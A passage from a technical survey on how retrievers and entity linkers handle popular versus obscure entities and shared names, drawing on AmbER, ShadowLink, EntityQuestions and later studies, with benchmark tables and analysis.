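| Other entities | BLINK | 44.7 | 24.9 | 10.1 | 80.6 | 68.3 |
| Other entities | Bootleg | 69.5 | 49.3 | 29.0 | 83.6 | 84.1 |

When only the first result was counted, every retriever did better on head entities than on tail entities in all 24 combinations of retriever, task (question answering, slot filling or fact checking) and collection. TF-IDF was about four times as accurate on head questions as on tail questions, and Bootleg was 1.3 to 1.4 times as accurate.

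The "all correct" column gives the share of sets in which the retriever put the right article first for every question. This measure follows from the argument about the two Lincolns, because a retriever that always returned the most popular entity with the name would get every head question right but every tail question wrong, and so would complete no sets. The published scores imply that head questions make up about 45% of the questions about people and 52% of the others. That retriever would therefore have an overall accuracy of about 45% and 52%, well above TF-IDF, DPR and BLINK in both collections and below only Bootleg, at 67% and 60%. "All correct" is a strict measure, since a retriever that was right 80% of the time would complete only about half of the sets with three questions. Even so, the best of the four systems did poorly, completing 36% of the sets about people and 29% of the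 others.

Chen and colleagues also measured entity confusion, the share of questions for which a retriever ranks the article of another entity in the same set above the correct one. On questions about people, DPR's rate was 2.6% for head entities and 27.0% for tail entities. The rates were 3.7% and 28.7% for Bootleg, and 27.9% and 76.1% for TF-IDF.

Comparing these figures with the error rates shows that the retrievers failed in different ways. Confusion is part of the total error, because the first result is always wrong when a namesake's article outranks the correct one. On tail questions about people, TF-IDF's first result was wrong 92.7% of the time, and a namesake outranked the right article in 76.1% of cases, so it usually found the name but picked the wrong person. DPR's first result was wrong almost as often, 92.1% of the time, but a namesake outranked the right article in only 27.0%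 of cases. In the other 65%, its first result was an article about something else. DPR did little better on famous people, with 80.4% errors and almost no confusion. Its low scores on people therefore reflect difficulty finding names more than difficulty choosing between people who share one.

The size of the popularity gap also mattered. Chen and colleagues defined it for each pair as

popularity gap = (views of the head entity − views of the tail entity) / views of the tail entity

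They grouped the pairs by popularity gap into bands 20 percentage points wide and calculated the difference in top-1 accuracy between head and tail questions in each band. Larger popularity gaps tended to go with larger differences in accuracy. However, they put every gap above 100% into a single band, so a pair with 2,100 and 1,000 views is grouped with a pair made up of a president and an obscure trombonist. The plot therefore cannot show whether the difference in accuracy keeps growing once one entity is hundreds of times more popular than the other.

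### Twenty results instead of one

A reader model usually receives several documents, so it may not matter much if the right one is ranked fifth. On the questions about works, companies and other non-human entities, Bootleg's gap between 69.5% on the head and 49.3% on the tail disappears when the first twenty results count, with scores of 83.6% and 84.1%. DPR's gap persists, at 77.9% and 47.8%, and is slightly wider than before.

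Bootleg draws its candidates from a table of names, and the sets contain fewer than three entities on average, so its top 20 should usually have room for all of them. Its top-20 score therefore measures how often the right article was on the list, not whether Bootleg could identify it. DPR has no such table, so it has to rank an obscure entity's article against everything else in Wikipedia.

The longer list also changes the ranking of the retrievers. On questions about people, TF-IDF and DPR do about equally badly with one result. With twenty, TF-IDF finds the right article for 64.8% of tail questions and DPR for 25.3%, so TF-IDF would be a much better choice here for a system with a good reader.

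### How much the reader contributes

To find out whether readers also favour famous entities, Chen and colleagues compared ordinary retrieval with the oracle setting, where the reader is given the correct document. For questions, they trained a RoBERTa model (a refined version of BERT) on Natural Questions and scored it by F1, here the word overlap between its answer and the correct one. On non-human entities, it scored 85.1 on head questions and 81.8 on tail questions with the correct document, and 31.3 and 20.4 with DPR's first twenty documents. The gap between head and tail grew from about 3 points to 11, so most of it came from retrieval.

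The reader still accounts for much of the fall in the scores themselves. DPR's twenty documents included the right one for 77.9% of head questions and 47.8% of tail questions. If the reader had done as well on those questions as in the oracle setting and scored zero on the rest, it would have scored about 66 on head questions and 39 on tail questions, roughly twice its actual scores. The reader's errors in picking an answer out of twenty documents lowered the head score more than missing documents did, while missing documents were the larger factor for tail questions.

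Slot filling doesn't follow the same pattern. With the correct document, the model for that task scored slightly higher on tail entities (84.3) than on head entities (80.1). With DPR's documents, it scored 18.6 on both, even though DPR found far more of the correct documents for head entities. A weak reader can therefore hide a difference in retrieval.

The oracle results for questions about people contain an error. They give 77.7 for the head, 83.0 for the tail and 71.4 overall, but the overall score is a weighted average of the other two and cannot be lower than both. If the head and overall figures are correct, the tail score would have to be about 66, and the reader model would score more than 11 points lower on the tail than on the head. If another figure is wrong, there may be no such gap, so these results can't show whether one exists.

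The oracle setting also provides only one document about one entity, so it doesn't test whether readers can keep entities with the same name apart, as they must in practice. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) gave language models several documents about different people with the same name and asked questions such as "Where was Michael Jordan educated?" The models of the time often gave ambiguous answers or merged facts about different people. Even when a retriever finds the right article by returning one for every Michael Jordan, the reader still has to tell them apart.

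### Whether the design could produce the gap

Since a program wrote the questions, they might be harder or less clear than they look. Chen and colleagues asked seven people to answer about 120 of them. For each question, participants saw three articles about entities with the same name, picked the relevant one, and looked for the answer in it. They picked the right article every time for questions about people and 97.9% of the time for the others. Choosing from the same three articles, the best retrievers were right 79.6% and 74.1% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. DPR reached 69.1% on people, far above its accuracy when searching all of Wikipedia, which fits the evidence that it often fails to find the name at all.

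People gave the exact reference answer only 78.8% and 77.5% of the time, not far above the automatic reader's 71.8% and 75.5%. This is mostly because the scoring rejects answers worded differently from the reference. The study shows that the questions are generally answerable, but it used only about 120 of them, so a few percent could be defective without anyone noticing.

Gaps in Wikidata are one source of defective questions. Suppose the president had also played an instrument, but Wikidata did not list it. A question about Abe Lincoln's instrument would then fit both men, but a retriever that returned the president would be marked wrong. If Wikidata also omitted the trombonist's military service, a question about Abe Lincoln's battles would fit both men, and returning the president would be marked correct. A preference for famous entities would lower the tail score in the first case and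 raise the head score in the second, so missing facts exaggerate popularity bias. The user study suggests that such cases are rare.

Odd aliases probably have the opposite effect. Wikidata lists "The Big Cactus" as a name for the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal, so the program could generate a question about what sport The Big Cactus played. Famous people presumably have more of these nicknames than obscure people do, and a retriever whose training data rarely or never included the nickname would lose points on a head question.

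The templates affect the scores. BLINK put the right article first for 35.2% of the questions about non-human entities, but for only 5.7% of the slot-filling queries built from the same facts. Bootleg's score fell from 59.8% on questions to 3.5% on claims. The absolute scores are therefore of little use for predicting performance on questions that people write, although systems did better on head entities whatever the wording. The range of subjects is also narrow. More than half of the facts about people concern their sport, team or playing position, and 45% of the facts about non-human entities concern the casts or screenwriters of films.

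Chen and colleagues were surprised that TF-IDF, which learns nothing from training data, also did better on the head. They suggested that famous entities have longer articles in which the query's words occur more often. Later results count against this explanation. Leszczynski and colleagues repeated the test on a version of Wikipedia without disambiguation pages and lists. Across all tasks, TF-IDF averaged 22.9% on the head and 20.8% on the tail, compared with about 24% and 7% in Chen and colleagues' results. The long articles were still in the collection, so they can't have been the main cause. Either the removed pages or some difference in the software seems to have produced most of TF-IDF's apparent bias. DPR averaged 34.8% on the head and 16.3% on the tail, close to its original results, which makes its bias more credible.

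*TABi* also offers a partial remedy. Leszczynski and colleagues trained a dense retriever on several kinds of task at once, and its top-1 accuracy on tail entities was 29.1 points higher than that of existing systems. Most of the improvement came from this multi-task training, but teaching the retriever to place questions about the same type of entity close together added nearly 6 points. The idea is that the words "team" and "play" point to an athlete, and a retriever can learn this from famous athletes and apply it to obscure ones.

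The last weak point is the use of page views to measure popularity, since another measure might have put a different entity at the head of some sets. Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig (2026), in *Think Before You Link*, ranked the entities in a multilingual test by 15 measures, including page views, links and the number of language editions with an article. On average, two measures had only 37% of the entities in their bottom 5% in common. One linker lost almost as much accuracy on the entities with the fewest Wikidata statements (37.0 points) as on those with the fewest page views (37.7 points), although these were largely different entities. Another measure could easily reverse the order of pairs in which the head leads by 10% or 20%, but not of pairs that include a president.

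### Rarity or a famous namesake

A tail entity in an AmbER set is at a disadvantage both because it is less popular and because it shares its name with something better known. Provatorova, Vakulenko and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes*, separated these disadvantages with a test set called ShadowLink. In their terms, one entity overshadows another if it has the same name and is more common, as the basketball player Michael Jordan overshadows the well-known computer scientist.

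ShadowLink tests entity linking, so each item is a short text containing a name rather than a question. Provatorova and colleagues took groups of entities that share a name from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages and measured how common each entity was by the number of Wikipedia pages that link to it. They called the most common entity in each group Top and the others Shadow. For the texts, they went to the outside web pages that the articles cite, found sentences that mentioned an entity by its full name, and replaced that name with the shared one. "John Smith" and "Paul Smith" might both become "Smith". They also collected a Tail set of entities with at most 56 links, which was the median for Shadow entities, so the Tail entities are, if anything, more obscure than the Shadow ones. Most Tail entities don't share their name with another entity, whereas every tail entity in AmbER does. The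 experiments used 904 entities each from Top, Shadow and Tail.

Tail entities were the easiest for most linkers, though they should have been the hardest if rarity caused the errors. GENRE, which generates the entity's name token by token, had an F-score of 93 on Tail, 42 on Top and 26 on Shadow. REL, another linker from 2020, scored 91, 54 and 21. For a linker that always gives an answer, the F-score equals the percentage of names it gets right. The best of the eight linkers on Shadow scored only 35. DBpedia Spotlight was an exception on Tail, where it scored 19 because it seldom gave an answer, although 97% of the answers it gave were correct.

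ShadowLink has no group of famous entities with unique names, so it can't measure the effect of rarity directly. But GENRE could have scored at most 100 on such a group, so rarity lowered its score by at most 7 points. Sharing a name lowered the score much more, even for the most common entity with that name. The score was another 16 points lower for less common entities with a shared name.

The texts averaged about 29 words, and replacing full names made them less informative than the originals. Two people each examined 91 of them to check that they still contained enough information. They found 85% sufficient, and on those they scored about 95 and did no worse on Shadow entities. The missing context therefore explains only a small part of the linkers' errors.

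Provatorova and colleagues also tested which entity each linker chose by default, by placing the shared names in sentences that would suit almost any entity, such as "This reminded me of Smith today". On Shadow texts, 51% of REL's answers and 44% of GENRE's were wrong and the same as the default, despite the added context. Graciotti and colleagues found a similar tendency in their nineteenth-century music periodicals, where GENRE and its multilingual version favoured popular entities more strongly than the other specialised linkers did.

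The right entity was sometimes missing from the candidates a linker had to choose from. *Focusing on Context is NICE* (2022) used REL to list candidates for each ShadowLink name and dropped the items whose list lacked the right entity, which left 614 Top and 491 Shadow items. If it started from the same 904 items of each type, the lists missed 32% of the Top entities and 46% of the Shadow ones.

### Namesakes in 2025 and 2026

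Newer systems have greatly reduced the advantage of the famous entity, but names with several meanings are still harder than unique ones. The table gives scores on ShadowLink. The first three rows come from the original experiments, the fourth from Rücker and Akbik (2025), in *Evaluating Design Decisions for Dual Encoder-based Entity Disambiguation*, and the last two from Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Don't Train*. The setups differ, so small differences between the old and new rows mean little. (The AIDA in the first row is a linker, not the collection of news stories with the same name.)

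| System | Top | Shadow | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA (2011) | 56 | 35 | 67 |
| REL (2020) | 54 | 21 | 91 |
| GENRE (2020) | 42 | 26 | 93 |
| VERBALIZED (2025) | 65.9 | 66.3 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, BM25 candidates (2026) | 86.8 | 74.8 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, VERBALIZED candidates (2026) | 84.8 | 83.8 | 97.8 |

VERBALIZED is a dense linker that compares a name in its document with a short description of each entity. Rücker and Akbik trained it against difficult wrong answers, such as Italy the country when the text referred to the Italian rugby team. It does equally well on Top and Shadow, so it has no measurable preference for the more common entity. But both scores are about 32 points below its score on Tail, so ambiguous names are still a problem for it even without popularity bias.

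In Polat and colleagues' system, a retriever lists 16 candidates, and a language model reads their descriptions and picks one. BM25 ranked the right Shadow entity first only 12.3% of the time but included it in the first 16 in 84.0% of cases. GPT-5.4-mini, choosing from those candidates, scored 74.8. As with Bootleg on the AmbER sets, a longer list usually contains the right entity when the first result is wrong, but here the model that chooses from the list is much better.

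Some popularity bias remains in the last row, though the row appears to have none. VERBALIZED's lists contained the right entity for 95.4% of Shadow items and 89.6% of Top items. When the right entity was listed, GPT-5.4-mini therefore chose it roughly 88% of the time for Shadow and 95% for Top. The better lists for Shadow happened to offset the model's tendency to choose the more common entity. Polat and colleagues describe news texts in which "England" clearly meant the national football team, but the model picked the country even though the team was among the candidates.

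Language models use context to separate entities that share a name. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) examined the internal representations of Llama-2 7B (2023). In the initial layer, the representations of "Georgia" the country and "Georgia" the US state were mixed. By layer 8 they were clearly separate, and the model's score for separating ambiguous names had risen from 0.38 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

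Shared names also made retrieval harder in a comparison that was not designed around popularity. In *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) studied research papers whose titles begin with a method's name, such as the 148 papers called PRISM. They compared 1,400 papers that share a name with 1,400 that don't, matched by year, field and title length. Each query consisted of the name and three words from the paper's abstract. When BM25 searched the titles, it ranked the right paper first for 85.1% of the unique names and 59.4% of the shared ones. E5, a 2022 dense retriever that could also search the abstracts, scored 94.8% and 87.9%. This second test was easier than most real searches because the queries used words taken directly from the abstracts, but the gap was still about 7 points.

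Ning and colleagues also found that similar namesakes are the hardest to tell apart. When exactly two papers shared a name and BM25 only had to choose between them, it was right 80.0% of the time if they were on different topics and 66.9% if they were on the same one. AmbER avoids the harder kind of case by design, because its program removes any property that both namesakes have. For example, two guitarists with the same name would never get a question about their instrument. Real users do ask about such pairs, so the AmbER scores may well underestimate the difficulty.

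Fame seems to hurt accuracy much less when the names differ. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two scientists with different names. The models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, whereas a general bias toward famous people would have led to more. In one GPT setting, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others.

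Rare entities can be harder to handle even when their names are unique, depending on the task. A linker that sees a unique name has little left to decide, but a model that answers from memory must have learned the fact. Maharjan and Liu (2026) did not select entities for shared names in *ShadowBench*. When their questions named the person, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored about 78% on obscure actors, while Claude scored above 98% on popular entities. Dense retrievers can also have trouble with rare entities. DPR failed on many AmbER questions without confusing any namesakes, and Sciavolino and colleagues found that it also fails on simple questions about rare entities whose names are not shared.

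## EntityQuestions: simple questions that reversed a ranking

In 2021, Sciavolino and colleagues found that the advantage of dense retrievers over word matching did not hold for very plain questions, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" That advantage had appeared in 2020 on Natural Questions, where DPR found a correct passage far more often than BM25, even after training on only 1,000 questions.

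Sciavolino and colleagues' test set, EntityQuestions, covers 24 common Wikidata relations, including place of birth, spouse, author and headquarters, with one question template for each. The facts come from T-REx, which matches Wikidata triples with Wikipedia sentences that express them, so the answers should be in Wikipedia. The researchers required more than 2,000 triples per relation and left out relations with only a few possible answers, such as gender. They then randomly sampled up to 1,000 facts per relation and averaged the 24 accuracies, so that every relation counts equally.

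They tested two versions of DPR, one trained on Natural Questions alone and one on four question sets, including TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The table gives top-20 retrieval accuracy in percent.

| Questions | DPR, one training set | DPR, four training sets | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1 | 79.4 | 64.4 |
| EntityQuestions, average | 49.7 | 56.7 | 72.0 |
| Who is the author of [E]? | 75.7 | 77.8 | 73.0 |
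| What position does [E] play? | 75.7 | 71.5 | 74.3 |
| What is the capital of [E]? | 77.3 | 78.9 | 90.6 |
| Where was [E] born? | 25.4 | 41.8 | 75.3 |
| Who is [E] married to? | 35.6 | 48.1 | 89.7 |
| Who is [E]'s child? | 19.2 | 33.8 | 85.0 |

The first version of DPR leads BM25 by 15.7 points on Natural Questions and trails it by 22.3 on EntityQuestions. BM25 did better on 21 of the 24 relations, and its lead was largest on questions about people. (An appendix to the original paper swaps the labels for "What position does [E] play?" and "What is [E] famous for?"; the table above has the right one.)

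The scoring rule probably makes DPR look better than it is. A passage counts as correct if it contains the answer, whatever its subject. Twenty passages about the wrong footballers will very likely include the word "midfielder", which may be why DPR did about as well as BM25 on playing positions. A passage about the wrong person is much less likely to contain the name of the right spouse or child by accident.

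When DPR retrieves the wrong passages, they are often about names that resemble the one in the question. For Arve Furset, a Norwegian jazz musician, its top three passages were about Gard Agdi (a figure in Norse legend), Yrsa (a legendary queen) and Arvid Noe (an alias of a Norwegian sailor). For a question about where the rock band Mason Proper was founded, it returned passages about George Mason, the history of Freemasonry and the surname Mason. For the television series *Veep*, its first two results were about Beep the Meep, an alien from a *Doctor Who* comic strip.

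REALM, another dense retriever from 2020, also did worse than BM25 on EntityQuestions, even though it had been trained to fill in names and dates deleted from text, which ought to help with entities. It averaged 59.9%, while BM25 scored 79.5% on the same passages. These passages were longer than the ones DPR searched.

### Accuracy by popularity

To find out whether obscure entities were the cause, Sciavolino and colleagues examined the place-of-birth, headquarters and creator relations. For each relation, they randomly sampled up to 1,000 facts from each of eight popularity groups with equal total numbers of Wikipedia links. They also made a second test from all the facts whose subject appears in a Natural Questions training question.

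DPR did well on the most popular group of entities, but its accuracy fell quickly as entities became rarer, while BM25's accuracy changed much less. DPR also generally did better on entities from its training questions than on random entities in the same popularity group, so training on an entity seems to help beyond the effect of its popularity. Some of this advantage may still come from popularity, because the lowest group covers a very large number of entities, and those that appear in people's search queries are probably among its better-known members.

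### Why rare names blur together

BM25 gives a rare surname a large weight, but a dense retriever has no such rule. DPR is built on BERT, which has a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word pieces. BERT splits a name that isn't in this vocabulary into pieces that also occur in many other names.

For a question with representation q, the difference between the scores of two passages p₁ and p₂ is

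q · p₁ − q · p₂ = q · (p₁ − p₂)

If both passages are short biographies of Norwegian musicians, and the encoder has learned little about either name, p₁ and p₂ will be nearly the same. The passages' scores then differ only slightly, so small errors in q can put the wrong musician first. A famous name appears in enough training examples for the encoder to move its passage away from its neighbours.

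*What Are You Token About?* (2022) provides some evidence for this account. It converts each dense representation into a ranking of words by how strongly the representation encodes them. For passages that BM25 had found, the study checked how DPR's representations ranked the words that mattered for the match. When DPR failed to retrieve a passage, at least one of these words tended to rank much lower than when it succeeded, a pattern the study calls "token amnesia". This finding is a correlation, but adding information about the words back into the representations also improved retrieval.

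*Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers* (Yamada, Ri and colleagues, 2025) tests the idea more directly. Its retriever, KPR, looks up names in a dictionary of 7.2 million Wikipedia entities and adds a separate list of numbers for each entity it finds. It computes these numbers from passages that link to the entity, with the name masked, so they reflect the contexts in which the entity appears. On EntityQuestions, a DPR model trained on the four question sets had a top-20 accuracy of 56.8%, and adding the entity numbers raised it to about 69%. With random numbers instead, accuracy still reached 64.9%. Random numbers contain no information about who Arve Furset is, but they give his name the same distinctive mark in the question and in the passage. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement therefore required no knowledge of the entities, as one would expect if the main problem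 is that the encoder has trouble telling their names apart.

Newer dense retrievers also depend on how a name is spelled. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of passages that differed in one controlled way. For the question "When was Seyhun born?", retrievers gave a higher score to a passage that spelled the name "Seyhun" than to the same passage with "Houshang Seyhoun". They also preferred passages that repeated the name. The original Contriever, which was not trained on search questions, tended to score a sentence containing only the name higher than one containing both the name and the answer. Dense retrievers evidently respond to names, but a partial match, such as between "Veep" and "Beep", can mislead them.

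### Unfamiliar entities or unfamiliar questions

Popularity cannot be the whole explanation, because DPR can learn to handle unfamiliar entities. Sciavolino and colleagues trained it further on up to 8,000 facts for a single relation, with no words or word pieces shared between the training and test facts. If DPR had struggled only because the test entities were unfamiliar, this training should not have helped much. The table shows top-20 accuracy after the training.

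| Further training | Place of birth | Headquarters | Creator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 70.0 | 54.1 |
| Both encoders, same wording as the test | 73.9 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| Both encoders, different wording | 74.7 | 79.9 | 76.2 |
| Passage encoder only | 72.8 | 84.2 | 78.0 |
| Question encoder only | 45.4 | 72.8 | 73.4 |
| BM25, for comparison | 75.3 | 85.0 | 72.6 |

DPR's accuracy on birthplace questions nearly tripled, to within 1.4 points of BM25, and it overtook BM25 on questions about creators. The exact wording mattered little, since a model trained on "What is the birthplace of [E]?" did just as well on "Where was [E] born?" Unfamiliar kinds of question therefore contributed to DPR's errors, as did unfamiliar entities. The two causes interact, since DPR could answer an unfamiliar kind of question about a famous entity, or a familiar kind about an obscure one, but did poorly when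 both the kind of question and the entity were unfamiliar.

DPR learned something general about names, but most of what it learned applied only to the relation it was trained on. After training on birthplaces, its average over all 24 relations rose from 49.7% to 56.2%. Much of that rise came from the birthplace questions themselves, and the other 23 relations gained only about 4.7 points on average. The corresponding gains were about 3.3 points after training on headquarters and 1.6 after training on creators.

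Training the passage encoder alone gave almost the full benefit. On birthplace questions, it raised accuracy by 47.4 points, compared with 20.0 for training the question encoder alone. A plot of the passage representations shows that the passages answering birthplace questions were bunched together before the extra training and spread out afterwards. This may explain the difference, because training the question encoder can move questions closer to the right group of passages but can't move those passages apart.

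This result is inconvenient for search systems because a new passage encoder means encoding all 21 million passages again, while a new question encoder works with the existing index. Sciavolino and colleagues therefore tried starting with a better passage encoder. They trained one version of DPR on Natural Questions and another on 70,000 questions from PAQ, a large collection of questions that a program generated from Wikipedia passages. The PAQ version averaged 59.3% on EntityQuestions and the Natural Questions version 45.1%. They then kept the passage encoders fixed and trained a separate question encoder for each relation, which raised the scores to 68.4% and 61.6%. The PAQ version came within four points of BM25, but it needed 24 question encoders and a way to choose among them. A single question encoder trained on all the relations reached 65.4%.

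The extra training also made DPR less accurate on Natural Questions. Training on birthplace questions lowered its accuracy there from 80.1% to 62.8%, below BM25's 64.4%. When Natural Questions was mixed into the training, accuracy on it fell only to 70.8%, but accuracy on birthplaces then reached only 52.0%, and the EntityQuestions average was 47.4%, lower than before any extra training. Without mixing, training on headquarters or creator questions lowered Natural Questions accuracy by about nine points in each case. Anyone who tuned DPR for one kind of tail question would therefore have to check whether it had become less accurate on ordinary questions.

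### Repeated questions in Natural Questions

If familiar questions are so much easier for a dense retriever, its score on Natural Questions depends on how closely the test set resembles the training set. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) compared 1,000 test questions from each of three datasets with the corresponding training questions. They found that 32.5% of the test questions in Natural Questions had a counterpart in the training set with the same meaning and answer, as did 33.6% in TriviaQA and 27.5% in WebQuestions. Most of the pairs differ by only a word or two. For example, the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" appears in the training set with "does" in place of "plays".

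Answers recur even more often than questions. In Natural Questions, 63.6% of test questions have an answer that also appears in the training set. Lewis and colleagues split the test accordingly and scored complete question-answering systems on each part by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is the same as the reference, ignoring details such as capitalization and punctuation.

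| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, repeated answer | New question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR with a reader | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B, closed-book | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| Copy the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The last system reads no documents. It uses DPR's representations to find the most similar training question and returns that question's answer, but on repeated questions it scored the same as the full DPR system. Repeated questions contribute about 0.325 × 69.4 = 22.6 points to DPR's overall score of 41.3, which is more than half. Fusion-in-Decoder, which reads 100 retrieved passages together, depended less on repeated questions.

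This overlap inflates systems' scores, especially on familiar entities. Lewis and colleagues expected frequent answers, such as countries and public figures, to be less common among the questions with new answers. The entities named in the questions probably follow the same pattern, because search logs contain more questions about famous entities.

BM25 gains nothing from the overlap because it does not train on questions, so part of DPR's lead on Natural Questions comes from repetition. Repetition is unlikely to account for all of it. Even if DPR retrieved a correct passage for every repeated question, its accuracy on the others would have to be (80.1 − 32.5) / 0.675, or about 70.5%, to produce its overall score of 80.1%. That would still be six points above BM25, provided that BM25 did equally well on both kinds of question. DPR was better at the sort of question people type into Google,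 but by less than the difference in overall scores.

### Whether the gap has closed

On average, the gap between dense retrievers and BM25 on EntityQuestions had closed by 2025. Yamada and colleagues tested general-purpose dense retrievers and measured top-20 accuracy of 70.8% for gte-base, 71.0% for bge-base and 72.4% for e5-base, compared with 71.2% for BM25. On Natural Questions, the three dense retrievers scored 77.0% to 86.2%, far ahead of BM25's 59.1%. BM25's scores differ slightly between studies because the setups differ. Adding KPR's entity embeddings to bge-base raised its EntityQuestions accuracy to 76.8%.

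On better-known entities, one early dense retriever, ANCE, already roughly matched BM25. In *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions*, Shavarani and Sarkar (2024) kept only questions about the 500,000 most-linked Wikipedia pages. They scored retrievers by the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the first passage containing the answer. DPR scored 0.456, BM25 0.522, and ANCE 0.536. ANCE is similar to DPR but trains against more difficult wrong passages.

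*RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that average accuracy hides a remaining gap on the tail. It divides EntityQuestions by the frequency of the entity in each question: 10 to 100 for long-tail entities, 100 to 10,000 for infrequent ones and above 10,000 for frequent ones. The table gives top-20 accuracy.

| Retriever | Long tail | Infrequent | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 63.5 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
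| Contriever | 53.3 | 61.0 | 67.6 |
| BGE | 60.3 | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| NV-Embed | 61.6 | 70.7 | 84.3 |
| Gemma | 61.1 | 71.5 | 82.7 |
| RPDR | 68.1 | 71.2 | 70.0 |

NV-Embed and Gemma are built on large language models. With twenty results, NV-Embed trails BM25 by only 1.9 points on the long tail, compared with 10.2 for Contriever. With ten, NV-Embed and Gemma are level with BM25 or slightly ahead. Both still have a popularity bias, however. NV-Embed's accuracy is 22.7 points higher on frequent entities than on the long tail. This gap is larger than Contriever's (14.3) or BM25's (5.7) because NV-Embed improved even more on frequent entities than on the long tail. On PopQA, the question set that Mallen and colleagues built, NV-Embed trailed BM25 by 4.5 points on the long tail.

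RPDR is the only dense retriever in the table that clearly beats BM25 on the long tail. It is a version of Contriever with extra training on generated questions about less popular entities. A second model reconstructs each question from Contriever's representation of it, and RPDR trains only on the questions that can be reconstructed well. The idea is that the retriever can learn to use a name if the name can be recovered from the representation. This should help it distinguish similar names, such as Pope John XIX and John X, the present Greek Orthodox Patriarch of Antioch. For a question about where John XIX was born, Contriever ranked the patriarch first, while RPDR ranked the pope first.

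The comparison favours RPDR, because it also trained on the 176,600 questions in EntityQuestions' own training set. That set covers every question pattern in the test, and Sciavolino and colleagues had already shown that training on these patterns helps greatly. A control version trained with randomly chosen generated questions reached 67.7% on the long tail, almost the same as RPDR's 68.1%. With ten results, RPDR led by more, 54.6% to 51.9%, but most of the improvement over Contriever still came without the round-trip selection. A dense retriever can therefore beat BM25 on tail entities after suitable training, but these results don't show that it would do so on kinds of question missing from its training data.

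Even with this training, unusual names remained difficult. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 of RPDR's failures and attributed 72% of them to names with rare characters or complex forms, such as Ernő Noskó, a Hungarian footballer. BM25 handles such names well if the spelling matches. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to send each question to either RPDR or BM25, which raised long-tail accuracy from 68.1% to 72.2%.

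Whether BM25 leads on tail questions depends on how success is measured. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the first ten results included the opening paragraph of the entity's own article. On long-tail questions, the rate was 41.7% for BM25, 56.9% for Contriever, 67.3% for NV-Embed and 72.6% for RPDR. Every dense retriever they tested beat BM25 on this measure. They advise treating these figures as a rough guide, because a script picked the paragraphs and nobody checked them.

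The two measures can disagree because the right article's opening often lacks the answer. In the questions that Shavarani and Sarkar kept, the first 100 words of the entity's article contained the answer 51.6% of the time, and the first 1,000 words 69.5%. Contriever had the answer somewhere in its first ten results for 42.9% of long-tail questions, so for at least 14% it found the right article's opening but no passage with the answer. Newer dense retrievers are therefore better at identifying obscure entities than the usual scores suggest. A reader that receives only those passages still can't answer from them, though a system that fetched the whole article might do much better. (The audit in the next section uses yet another measure, the retrieval probability score.)

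In the broadest recent comparison, *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, Velev and Spitz (2026) tested 33 retrievers on seven benchmarks, but they did not separate popular from obscure entities. One benchmark, BEIR, combines 14 collections, including scientific claims, financial questions and arguments. They scored it by nDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the first ten. NV-Embed-v2 averaged 0.612, BM25 0.427 and DPR 0.251. DPR beat BM25 only on Natural Questions, on which it had trained, which supports the view that unfamiliar questions largely explain its poor results on EntityQuestions. NV-Embed-v2 beat BM25 on 13 of the 14 collections, though it took 159 milliseconds per query on BEIR. On DBpedia-entity, which consists of searches for entities, NV-Embed-v2 scored 0.494 and BM25 0.318.

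As retrievers have come to use larger language models, they have brought more of those models' knowledge into the search. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) found that retrievers favour passages containing the answer the model already expects. One test question asks for the citizenship of Mukul Roy. Two invented passages differ only in the country, which is India, the expected answer, in one and Bulgaria in the other. A retriever that scored passages only on whether they addressed the question would rank the expected answer higher in about half of such pairs. DPR ranked it higher in 62.5% of them, Contriever in 72.3%, and the largest version of Qwen3-Embedding, a 2025 retriever, in 94.6%.

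In a harder version, the passage with the expected answer stated a different fact, such as "Mukul Roy died in India", while the other still gave his citizenship as Bulgaria. DPR ranked the off-topic passage higher 36.6% of the time, and the largest Qwen3-Embedding did so 65.0% of the time. Avigad and colleagues included only cases in which the model already scored the expected answer as more likely, so these rates do not apply to questions in general. The expected answer was also the true one, and in such cases the bias would often help.

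The bias does harm when the expected answer is out of date, or when a question has several right answers and the model has learned only one. Avigad and colleagues found the same preference on QAMPARI, whose questions have many correct answers. EntityQuestions would hardly reveal this preference, because a retriever asked for someone's children gets full credit for a passage that names the most famous child, even if it never finds the others.

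## An audit of retrievers on randomly drawn entities

*With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) draws entities at random from Wikidata and measures how reliably eight dense retrievers can find each one. Natural Questions starts from search queries and EntityQuestions from facts. Sampling entities directly avoids inheriting a question set's mix of entities. Among entities with a Wikipedia article, a famous one is no more likely to be drawn than an obscure one.

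*Retrievability* (Azzopardi and Vinay, 2008) had already proposed scoring documents rather than queries. In its simplest form, a document's retrievability is the share of a large set of queries for which it appears among the first k results. A document can score low just because few of the queries concern it, so Taghavi and colleagues gave each entity its own queries, taken from the entities linked to it.

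### The retrieval probability score

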